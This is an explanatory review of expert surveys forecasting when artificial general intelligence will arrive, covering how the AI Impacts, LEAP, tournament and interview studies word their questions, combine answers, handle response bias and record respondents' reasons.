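# When AGI will arrive: what surveys find and the reasons respondents give

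## What AGI surveys ask and how they collect reasons

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means artificial intelligence that does most or all intellectual work at least as well as people do, but the term has no agreed precise definition. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, treat it as a family of related concepts with no single threshold. Researchers have surveyed AI experts about when such systems will arrive since at least 2009. The surveys collect dates or probabilities, and some also collect the respondents' reasons. To use these results, readers need to know which event each date refers to and how the researchers obtained the reasons.

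### Two questions about AGI

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts and its collaborators surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Many of them answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore aspects of a task where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. They also had to consider when HLMI would be feasible, not when it would be adopted, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

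The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and surveys, asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) a different question in April and May 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the wording. The table compares the two questions.

| | HLMI question, 2023 | LEAP's AGI question, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Every task, physical work included | Economically useful non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation |
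| Standard to beat | Human workers | The 90th-percentile professional of 2025, on at least 90% of those tasks |
| Cost | Lower than for human workers | At most 5 times the cost of equivalent human labour |
| What has to happen | Machines could do the work, whether or not anyone uses them | A system is commercially available, and more than half of the panelists agree that AGI exists |

If a company sold software that outdid nearly all lawyers, accountants and engineers but cost three times their wages, and no robot could yet rewire a house, the software could count as AGI for LEAP, but HLMI would not have arrived. If a laboratory had a system that met every HLMI condition but declined to sell it, LEAP's AGI would not have arrived. A respondent could therefore give quite different years for AGI and HLMI without changing any belief about the technology. The wording also varies within the institute's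 own article, where a footnote describes AGI as a system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

LEAP relies on the panelists' own verdict, so its results need careful reading. An earlier LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked what share of panelists would choose each one. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the first report on the panel, presented the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the chance that the average expert gave to rapid progress. The blogger titotal objected, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, that a forecast of how votes will divide is not a probability that the event will happen. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate may still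 expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, and would then answer 20%. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its text, as a commenter noted under its *Introducing LEAP*. The 2026 AGI question avoids this problem because "more than half will agree" is an event that either happens or does not. However, it still concerns when panelists recognize AGI, which may be some time after the technology arrives.

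The AI Impacts surveys also ask about a second milestone, full automation of labour, which arrives when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents place it decades later than HLMI, although the two milestones look almost identical. Grace and colleagues told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, for both milestones. Sarma and colleagues, whose report was largely drafted by language models under human direction, misread this and describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

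### Four ways of collecting reasons

Many experts have given AGI forecasts without being asked for their reasons. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Thoughts on Artificial General Intelligence*, a canvassing from autumn 2023, 231 experts answered quantitative questions about AGI by 2040 but were not asked for a written answer on the subject. Other researchers have collected reasons through a fixed list, open interviews, team rationales or a repeated panel.

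In the fixed-list method, researchers list possible causes and respondents rate them. The AI Impacts survey included a question of roughly this kind about the causes of AI progress. Because everyone rates the same items, researchers can compare groups of respondents or different years, and can handle thousands of answers without interpreting any prose. But respondents can't give a reason that isn't on the list. If the list offers computing power, data, funding and algorithms, a respondent can't answer that the decisive obstacle is continual learning (a system's ability to keep learning from experience after deployment). Ratings of past causes also don't show what respondents expect in the future, since someone may credit computing power with most of the progress so far and still believe that more of it won't produce AGI.

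In an open interview, respondents don't choose from a list of reasons. The interviewer asks when AGI will come and why, follows up on vague answers, and records the conversation. Coders then label the reasons in the transcripts so that similar ones can be counted together. Interviews can reveal reasons the researchers hadn't considered, and follow-up questions can establish what somebody means by "it doesn't really understand". But interviews take time, which keeps samples small, and the totals depend on the coders' decisions, such as whether to count "no real understanding" and "no model of the physical world" as one reason or two. Having two people code the same transcripts separately shows how consistently they apply the labels, but not whether the labels are good. And if 10 out of 50 people mention the cost of chips, that doesn't mean the other 40 rejected it as a reason.

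Team rationales come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that the 169 forecasters comprised 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a top accuracy record in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-range questions. The organisers put the forecasters into teams and rewarded them for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Each team then wrote a rationale summarising its members' main arguments. The rationales are useful because they often give both a reason and the reply to it, but they are much less useful for estimating how many forecasters held a view. A phrase such as "some team members think" could cover two people or ten, and on one of the AGI questions only 27 to 32 superforecasters and 12 to 15 experts gave forecasts. Hadshar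 also marks two passages that were tagged as arguments for lower forecasts but supported higher ones.

The tournament also shows how a question's wording can affect the reasons people give. One question asked for the date of a single system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to expose the machine), answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. One team argued that probably nobody was trying to build a system with exactly those four abilities, so the criteria might not be met until someone built a far more capable system that had them as a by-product. This is a sound reason for a late answer, but it concerns the test more than the difficulty of AGI. The forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of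 ChatGPT, so their remarks about the state of the technology are old.

In a repeated panel, the same people forecast several times, and each person explains their own forecasts. LEAP, one such panel, began in June 2025 with 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, alongside superforecasters and members of the public; 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first and eighth waves. Murphy and colleagues report that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and that their rationales averaged 92 words. Researchers still have to code the rationales, but they can match each one to that person's forecast and see whether the reasons change when the forecast does. They can also find disagreements that don't show in the numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that forecasters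 who agree on the direction of AI's effects often disagree deeply about why. Some attribute the rush to build data centres to a bubble, while others expect AI agents to raise company revenues enormously. However, 92 words have room for perhaps two or three considerations, so a rationale of that length is more likely to contain the argument foremost in the writer's mind than everything that shaped the forecast.

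### How developers train a model

Much of what respondents write assumes some knowledge of how developers make an AI system. Most current systems rest on a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training a language model begins with random parameters and a huge body of text. Given a passage, the network predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training program measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it, repeating this step until the predictions become good. Developers then usually train the model further, on examples of helpful answers or on problems where a program can score the result. When a customer uses the finished model, its parameters normally don't change. Engineers call this use inference, and LEAP's definition caps its cost at five times that of human labour.

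Data, in this vocabulary, means the text, images or other material that the model learns from. Compute is a looser word. Sarma and colleagues use it for computing resources of every kind, while *training compute* refers to the number of arithmetic operations that go into training one model. For language models of the usual design there is a handy approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

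The factor of 6 arises because each token takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to work out the corrections. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text would thus need roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Doubling either the parameters or the tokens doubles the number of operations. Investment matters to the argument because someone has to buy and power the chips that run these operations.

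Scaling means improving models by using more compute, data and parameters without changing the basic method. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute developers need to reach a given level of performance. If a better training procedure reaches last year's level with a third of the operations, efficiency has tripled, and developers can save the money or spend it on a stronger model. The two gains multiply, so a laboratory with four times the compute and three times the efficiency can get results that would have taken twelve times the compute under the old procedure.

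### Three forms of reason

However surveys collect them, most technical reasons for a date amount to one of three claims: current AI methods are enough and developers will take them far enough; AGI needs a new paradigm, which may come; or a hard limit makes AGI impossible.

The claim that current methods are enough to reach AGI by a given date has two premises. The first is that today's methods would produce AGI given some attainable amount of compute, data and algorithmic refinement. A tournament team in 2022 called this the scaling hypothesis and summarised it as the view that AGI requires no further theoretical breakthrough. The second premise is that developers will reach that amount by the given date. People can accept the scaling hypothesis and still expect a long wait if they think the money will run out. Another team, for example, argued that spending on training, if it continued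 on its trend, would soon exceed the total budgets of even the biggest companies.

A new paradigm is a basic change of method that is not part of current approaches. People who think AGI needs one believe current methods lack something that neither scale nor modest improvements will provide. A large enough algorithmic improvement starts to look like a new method, so two people coding the responses could classify the same remark differently.

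Someone who thinks AGI needs a new paradigm could still expect it soon, depending on how quickly they think somebody will find the missing idea. If the chance of finding it is 5% each year, the chance of having it within 20 years is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. At 1% a year, it is about 18%. Two forecasters can therefore agree that current methods are inadequate but expect AGI at different times because they disagree about the speed of discovery. Developers would also need time to turn the idea into a working system, though perhaps not much if it ran on existing data centres. One team in the 2022 tournament thought that AGI would take at least one paradigm shift and probably several, and added that predicting when a scientific breakthrough will occur is extremely difficult. That difficulty supports a wide range of dates. To support a late date, the team would have had to argue that such breakthroughs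 are rare, or that several must come one after another.

A hard limit on AGI is a barrier that no feasible amount of money or research would remove. It implies that AGI will never arrive, or at least not within any period that matters to the survey. A shortage of chips is not a hard limit, since factories can make more. Nor is a ceiling on what present chips can do, if other hardware can exceed it. Tournament teams mentioned quantum computers and optical neural networks, which calculate with light, as possible sources of extra computing power.

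Surveys that ask when AGI will arrive need a way to handle the answer "never". In the 2023 data, Grace and colleagues replaced it with 100 million years, and they report that the exact number made no difference to their analysis. LEAP instead asked its panelists for the probability that a majority would agree AGI exists before 2100, and then for a year, assuming this happens. A panelist who believes a hard limit will prevent AGI can give a low probability, but their year applies only if they are wrong.

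Some reasons fall outside this division. Tournament teams cited war, legislation and catastrophe as things that could delay AGI. They also appealed to other people's forecasts and to the poor record of earlier predictions, which are arguments about whom to believe. Respondents to the HLMI question had to assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption, so someone who expects a devastating war could still give an early date without contradicting themselves.

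## The dates surveys give and how far the wording moves them

Most surveys of AI researchers have put a 50% chance of human-level AI around the middle of this century. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) counted 19 such surveys, the earliest from 1972. Every combined forecast fell after 2030, most of them between 2035 and 2050, although those from 2016 onwards were mostly later, between 2040 and 2070. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported one of the older surveys, from 2012 and 2013, in which the median estimate was a 50% chance around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

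AI Impacts has put almost identical questions to authors at leading AI venues four times since 2016, so its surveys are the best record of how opinion has changed. The earlier surveys covered NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, and the later ones added three more conferences and a journal. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. A Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives that survey's dates and response figures. The table compares the four surveys with one that Zhang and colleagues ran in 2019 and with the 2026 wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

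| Survey | Whom the researchers asked | Answers and response rate | What has to arrive | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 352; rate somewhat higher than in 2023 | HLMI: unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 524 (20%), of which 289 gave a usable date | Machines collectively do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 |
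| AI Impacts, 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 738 (17%) | HLMI | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 (15%) | HLMI | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Authors at six venues | 2,052 (10%), of which 1,580 entered the analysis | HLMI | 2042 |
| LEAP, 2026 | A standing panel of experts | At least 264, counting superforecasters | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

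### How the dates have moved

Between 2016 and 2024, the AI Impacts date came forward by 19 years. Because eight years also passed, the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18, according to Portfolio. The date moved by only one year in the six years up to the 2022 survey. It then moved by 13 years in the fourteen months to October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, and by five more in the next fourteen months.

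The large drop in 2023 doesn't seem to come from the change of sample. Grace and colleagues found that the NeurIPS and ICML authors, who made up 58% of respondents that year, had very similar opinions to the whole group. But 2042 lies inside the range that Müller and Bostrom reported from 2012, so researchers have returned to a date that experts already favoured then, after some years of giving later ones.

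Forecasts for narrower tasks moved much less. In both 2022 and 2023 the researchers asked about the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry. The 50% dates moved one year earlier on average, though they moved later for 11 of the tasks. Of the 18 tasks that also appeared in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates than in 2016. Respondents moved the final milestone earlier but not most of the tasks they had dated in 2016, which suggests that the earlier milestone date reflects a change in their general outlook more than revised forecasts for specific tasks.

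Because each survey draws a new sample, it is also hard to know whether individuals changed their minds. Zhang and colleagues wrote again to all 352 respondents from 2016 and could match the answers of 49. Their combined HLMI date was 2062 in 2016 and 2076 in 2019. With so few people the change was not statistically significant, but it was towards later dates, unlike the sharp move towards earlier dates that came after 2022.

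On Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts and revise them at any time, the dates are earlier. Grace and colleagues report that its median forecast was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. In July 2026, Metaculus showed October 2032 for the "first general AI system", so if both figures belong to the same question, the median has moved about a year later. The latest AI Impacts answers were already more than 18 months old when the group published them and don't cover 2025 or 2026, so they can't show whether AI researchers' dates moved earlier while those on Metaculus moved later.

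LEAP has more recent results, but they concern AI's expected impact rather than dates. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, its panelists rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Nearly three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

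### How three answers become one date

Researchers calculate a date such as 2047 by combining many respondents' answers. Half the respondents to the HLMI question are given three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimate how many years it will take to reach each. The other half are given three periods (10, 20 and 40 years) and estimate a probability for each. Either way, each person's answers give three points, each pairing a year with a probability. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data, Adamczewski (2024) explains how the researchers turn these points into a date and tests the choices they make.

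They begin by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three points. The curve gives the probability that HLMI has arrived within *t* years, so it starts at zero and climbs towards 100%. The AI Impacts researchers use the gamma distribution, which has two adjustable numbers, *k* and *θ*:

F(t) = 1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ) × ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

The number *k* sets the shape of the curve, *θ* stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes it level off at 100%. A computer finds the *k* and *θ* that minimise the sum of the squared differences between the curve and the three stated probabilities. In 2023, respondents asked to supply years gave median answers of 5 years for a 10% chance of HLMI, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. If one respondent gave those answers, a curve with *k* = 1.5 and *θ* = 17 years would fit them well, giving 10%, 50% and 88% at those points.

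Other answers fit badly, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't pass through every set of three points. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent put the chance within 150 years at 90%, while the fitted curve put it at 99.98%, which cuts the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in five thousand. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that match all three points exactly, and the combined forecast hardly changed, apparently because most of the original fits were acceptable. Zhang and colleagues note that a gamma curve also always rises to 100% eventually, so it can't represent the view that HLMI may never arrive.

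The researchers then average all the curves year by year. If three respondents' curves give 90%, 20% and 10% for 2045, the combined forecast for 2045 is 40%, even though two of the three think HLMI by then is unlikely. The published date is the year in which this average reaches 50%, so "a 50% chance by 2047" doesn't mean that half of the respondents expect HLMI by 2047.

Adamczewski prefers to take the median of the curves in each year, which would give 20% in the example. This stops a few confident optimists from raising the forecast for the early years and a few confident sceptics from lowering it for the late ones, so the combined curve is steeper. He has very low confidence that this is an improvement, and chose the median only because it gives the same result whether he combines the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability. Zhang and colleagues used a third method,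 taking the median of *k* and the median of *θ* across respondents. Applied to the 2016 answers, it gave 2058, against the 2061 that AI Impacts reports. The method of combining answers thus makes little difference to the middle of the forecast, though it can change the early and late years a great deal.

### Tasks or occupations

The choice of question makes a much larger difference. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the one on full automation of labour. The combined 50% date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation, and the 10% dates were 2027 and 2037. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar views about AI.

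The gap is odd because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it should be possible to build machines that do the same for every occupation. Grace and colleagues reason that HLMI either implies full automation or suggests that it is close. Yet the gap between the dates was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in the 2024 survey, for which Portfolio gives a full-automation date of 2098.

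In *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 results, thezvi asked whether respondents really expect people to have AI that does everything better and then "effectively sit on that for several generations". Probably very few do. One group dated HLMI and another dated full automation, so the 69-year gap comes from comparing different people's answers. Similar groups gave very different answers to nearly the same question, which is a problem for the survey's precision but doesn't show that any respondent believes something absurd.

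Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. This may explain part of the gap, but it could explain seven decades only if respondents thought a long and severe disruption quite likely. The questions also differed in their lead-up. Before dating full automation, respondents dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured such a job may answer with it in mind, while someone asked about "every task" may answer from a more general impression of how capable AI will be. This explanation seems more plausible, but confirming it would require an experiment that varied the lead-up.

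The researchers also used a third method to estimate a date. They asked people what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they started working in it, then assumed that progress would continue at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. This gives the earlier date a little support, but each projection covers only one area of research, and AI could reach human level in, say, computer vision long before it matched people at everything.

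People who read about the survey second-hand mostly see the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at 20 publications that cited the 2023 results and found seven that reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the date for full automation. He proposes pooling the answers to the two questions with equal weight, which puts the chance at 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Pooling would stop people from picking the date that suits them, but 2073 is a generation away from both of the dates it replaces, and Adamczewski is only moderately confident that pooling is right.

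His reanalysis also shows how much individuals disagree, which the published averages hide. In the pooled forecasts for 2048, a quarter of the probabilities were below 1% and another quarter were above 60%. Some of this spread comes from the wording, since the pool mixes different questions.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

Respondents give earlier dates for HLMI when asked for a year than when asked for a probability. In 2023, people asked how long it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 50% gave a median of 20 years. People asked for the probability of HLMI within a given number of years gave a median of 30% for 20 years, and their median reached 50% only at 40 years. After the researchers fitted curves to the answers, the 50% date was 17 years away (about 2040) for the first question and 34 years away (about 2057) for the second. The published date of 2047 combines the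 two.

The answers on full automation differed even more. People asked for the year when its chance would reach 50% gave a median of 70 years away, while those asked for probabilities gave a median of 10% for the next 50 years. The same effect appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues found that asking for years shortened the forecast wait by 57%, and in their fullest statistical model the form of the question was the only significant predictor of a respondent's date.

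By contrast, an easier definition made no visible difference. Zhang and colleagues required machines to do only 90% of economically relevant tasks, and to beat only the median worker, where the 2016 survey had required every task. The dates from the two surveys, analysed in the same way, were 2060 and 2058, although an easier target should come sooner. Respondents may have been reacting to the general idea of human-level AI more than to the exact definition. Definitions must matter at some point, though, since 22% of the 103 researchers in an October 2026 Cybernews poll, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), answered that AGI already exists.

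These effects make any single date unreliable, but they distort comparisons over time less. AI Impacts uses the same mixture of wordings in every survey, so any bias should affect each year's answers in roughly the same way. In 2023, even the HLMI wording that produces later dates gave a shorter wait (34 years) than the combined forecast from 2022 (37 years). The evidence that researchers now expect HLMI sooner is therefore much better than the evidence that it will arrive in any particular year.

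### Who answers

In 2023, 85% of the people contacted did not reply, so those who did may have been unusual. If people who expect HLMI soon find such a survey more interesting, they will reply more often and make the survey's date earlier.

AI Impacts tried to prevent this mainly by getting more people to respond. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team found addresses for 20,066 authors, 92% of those on its list. In a pilot, it offered payment to 1,003 of them and none to another 1,003, and after comparing the response rates it offered everyone $50. About 1,600 of the addresses failed, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, of whom 95% reached the end. Katja Grace, defending the method in *FAQ* (October 2025), adds that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and that the team sent many reminders. In 2022, reminders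 had raised the response rate from 8 or 9% to about 17%.

The team also looked for signs of bias in its sample. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI will arrive, so enthusiasts can't have made up much of it. Authors with over 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted, and women about 66% as likely. People with an undergraduate degree from Asia were 84% as likely, and this group expects HLMI earlier than others, so a more representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date.

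In her most direct check, Grace excluded everyone who had given even moderate thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and the median estimate of the risk of human extinction or something similarly bad stayed at 5%. This is good evidence that worried people did not produce the survey's extinction figures. She doesn't report the same test for the HLMI date, where the equivalent concern would be about people who expect rapid progress.

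In 2024 the response rate fell to 10%, and the researchers also removed 472 replies from people they had invited by mistake. According to Portfolio, they think the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds names. Such people may well expect faster progress. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey published by the AI company Anthropic, found that 91% of its staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Over half the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. The staff chose to join Anthropic and have a stake in its success, so their forecasts may be too optimistic, but a survey that mostly misses people at leading AI companies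 doesn't represent the whole field.

Sarma and colleagues raise the concern that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential, since pessimists have less reason to make a career in it. The date could therefore be too early even if every author replied.

### Working out LEAP's date

LEAP's panel includes economists, policy researchers and other specialists as well as computer scientists, which reduces the last problem. However, its AGI date needs some arithmetic before anyone can compare it with the others. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that AGI exists. The median year of 2050 applies only if this happens. On the same condition, experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying each conditional chance by 0.8 gives a rough overall chance:

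| By the year | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. This is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the overall median is about 2057 or 2058. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047, so their overall chance by 2047 is again about 40%.

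Rounding aside, these figures are also approximate because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate answers, and the product of two medians need not equal the median of the products. Suppose three panelists give AGI chances of 100%, 80% and 30% of arriving before 2100, and chances of 20%, 50% and 90% of arriving by 2050 if it arrives before 2100. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. The panelists' overall chances for 2050 are 20%, 40% and 27%, with a median of 27%. We would need the individual answers to know how far the true figure for LEAP is from 40%.

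The AI Impacts date of 2042 carries no condition, so it is still better to compare it with the late 2050s than with 2050. It is a little surprising that LEAP's date is later, because its definition leaves out physical work and should in that respect be easier to meet, though some of its other requirements are stricter. The two surveys also asked different kinds of experts. We can't tell how much each of these differences contributes without asking the same people both questions.

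### The dispute over LEAP's 2030 scenarios

LEAP's earlier question covered slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. Murphy and colleagues at first reported the 23% forecast vote share for the rapid scenario as if it were a probability, and the blogger titotal objected to this error.

A panelist's forecast of the vote can differ greatly from the probability they give rapid progress. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 17% to choose it if progress is slower. Their forecast of the vote is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 17%, or about 23%. A second panelist who gives rapid progress a 30% chance, and expects 70% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 3% if it doesn't, also forecasts about 23%. Their published answers would be the same, although the second panelist thinks rapid progress is three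 times as likely as the first does.

Critics also complained that even the slowest of the three scenarios described very advanced AI. Panelists who expected less could only choose "slow". Readers who hear that experts mostly expect slow or moderate progress may also imagine something far more modest than the scenarios the panelists read. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its text, but it could not add a lower scenario to a question that panelists had already answered.

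## Which reasons respondents name, and how often

Five data sets record why respondents expect or doubt AGI, in different forms: ticks on a list, estimated percentages, labels on interview transcripts and arguments in written rationales. Their totals can't meaningfully be added together, but a reason that comes up under several methods is less likely to result from the design of one questionnaire.

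### A list of research approaches

Müller and Bostrom began their 2012 and 2013 questionnaire by asking which research approaches "might contribute the most" to developing HLMI. Respondents could tick as many of the 17 options as they liked. The question was partly intended to make people think about what HLMI would take before they estimated when it would arrive. Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is easier to achieve than the HLMI that AI Impacts later asked about.

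| Approach | Ticked by | Approach | Ticked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% | Evolutionary algorithms or systems | 29.0% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% | Another method that somebody already knows | 23.7% |
| Algorithms revealed by neuroscience | 42.0% | Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% | Algorithmic complexity theory | 20.7% |
| Faster computing hardware | 37.3% | No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |
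| Large-scale datasets | 35.5% | Swarm intelligence | 13.6% |
| Embodied systems (AI with a body) | 34.9% | Robotics | 4.1% |
| A method that is still completely unknown | 32.5% | Bayesian nets | 2.6% |
| Whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software) | 29.0% | | |

The shares add up to about 474%, so the average respondent ticked nearly five options. A tick is therefore weak evidence of how much weight a person gave to an approach, and it doesn't show whether they thought the approach would be enough on its own. Someone who ticked neural networks, faster hardware and an unknown method may have believed that AGI needed all three, or that any one of them might be enough.

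The sample was also unusual. Of the 170 people who answered, 72 had attended conferences devoted to AGI and 43 had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. Another 29 were among the 100 most cited authors in the field, and 26 belonged to the Greek association for AI. The groups gave similar answers, except that 46% of the AGI conference-goers ticked whole brain emulation and none of the most-cited authors did.

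About 30 people ticked "no method will ever contribute", which ought to mean that they thought HLMI would never come. But only 7 respondents ticked "never" when Müller and Bostrom asked for the year in which HLMI would become 50% likely. Most of the 30 must therefore have given a year or skipped the question. Some of them may have read the first option as "no single method will do it", a much weaker claim.

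Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people ticked and the dates they gave for HLMI. A link was plausible, since someone who thinks that AI needs a body, for instance, might expect a longer wait because building and testing robots is slow. With so few respondents and so many ticks each, they could have missed a modest link. Still, given this result, it isn't safe to assume that the reasons people name produced their dates.

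### Progress with less of each input

In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts measured how much weight respondents gave to different causes of AI progress. It asked them to imagine that AI research had received less of one input in the past, and to estimate how much less AI capabilities would have progressed. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives the wording and the median answers.

| Input | What respondents had to imagine | Median reduction in progress |
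|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Half as much researcher effort over the past decade | 25% |
| Funding | Half as much funding, in universities and in industry | 35% |
| Training data | Half as much effort to enlarge datasets and make them available | 50% |
| Algorithms | Half as much progress in algorithms, for example because insights came half as often | 50% |
| Hardware | The cost of computing hardware fell by a factor of 5 instead of 20 | 60% |

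Hardware has the highest figure, but respondents had to imagine a larger cut in hardware than in funding. By the end of the imagined period, a given sum would have bought only a quarter as much computing hardware as it really did. In the funding question, laboratories kept half their money throughout.

Even allowing for this, the median answer of 60% is high. A 20-fold fall in cost is about 4.3 halvings and a 5-fold fall is about 2.3, so the imagined past lacks 2 of the 4.3 halvings. If cheaper hardware had caused all the progress in AI, and each halving of its cost had contributed equally, progress would have been 46% smaller. Respondents may have believed that the latest halvings mattered most, perhaps because some abilities appear only in very large models. They may also have guessed without doing any arithmetic.

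The five medians add up to 220%, so they can't be shares of a single total. Some of the cuts overlap, because funding pays for both researchers and hardware. Inputs can also depend on one another. Bread needs both flour and yeast, for example, so taking away either one means losing the whole loaf. The answers fit a view in which better algorithms, more data and cheaper hardware each achieve little alone.

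The word "half" in the questions might partly explain the two answers of exactly 50%. But respondents were not simply repeating it, because they gave much lower figures for researchers and funding, where the questions also said "half". The low figure for researchers is plausible if extra people often duplicate each other's work or pursue less promising ideas.

### The Gates interviews

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of the field and its risks. According to Gates's *Interviews*, 92 were randomly selected from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and five were chosen by recommendation. Most interviewees were early in their careers; 38 were PhD students, and the median age was about 30. Anonymised transcripts of 83 interviews are public.

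Gates described AI systems that could replace people in all current jobs, including chief executive and scientist, and asked whether and when such systems would exist. At some point in the conversation, 73 of the 97 respondents said the systems would exist. Of these, 32% gave a date within 50 years, 40% said 50 to 200 years, 18% said more than 200 years, and 28% gave a very wide range. The shares add up to more than 100% because some people gave more than one answer.

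Another 21 people said that AGI would never come and did not change their minds. Their most common reason was that they couldn't see it happening based on current progress in AI, though the summary of findings doesn't give a count for this reason.

This reason doesn't support the answer "never", since somebody may still find a new paradigm. Some interviewees seem to have noticed this. Of the thirty who said at some point that AGI wouldn't happen, nine also gave a date for it, and two of those dates were within 50 years. Many of these researchers probably used "never" to mean "not in any future I can picture", which is a much weaker claim than saying a hard limit exists.

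The way Gates asked the question makes it hard to count reasons for expecting AGI. Before asking for a date, Gates typically recalled the progress in AI since 2012 and listed things that might continue it: investment, competition between nations, more researchers, better algorithms and better hardware, possibly including optical or quantum computers. Gates added that AI might instead hit a limit and need a paradigm shift. Interviewees therefore heard most of the main arguments on both sides before they answered. An interviewee who then mentioned quantum computers may have long held that opinion or may just have been responding to Gates.

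The coding adds further uncertainty. One person who had not done the interviews assigned most of the labels, and Gates corrected some. Nobody systematically rechecked the labels, and the coders did not work blind. Gates also chose some questions based on what seemed likely to interest the interviewee. These faults matter more for a ranking of specific reasons than for a broad result, such as the three quarters who expected AGI eventually.

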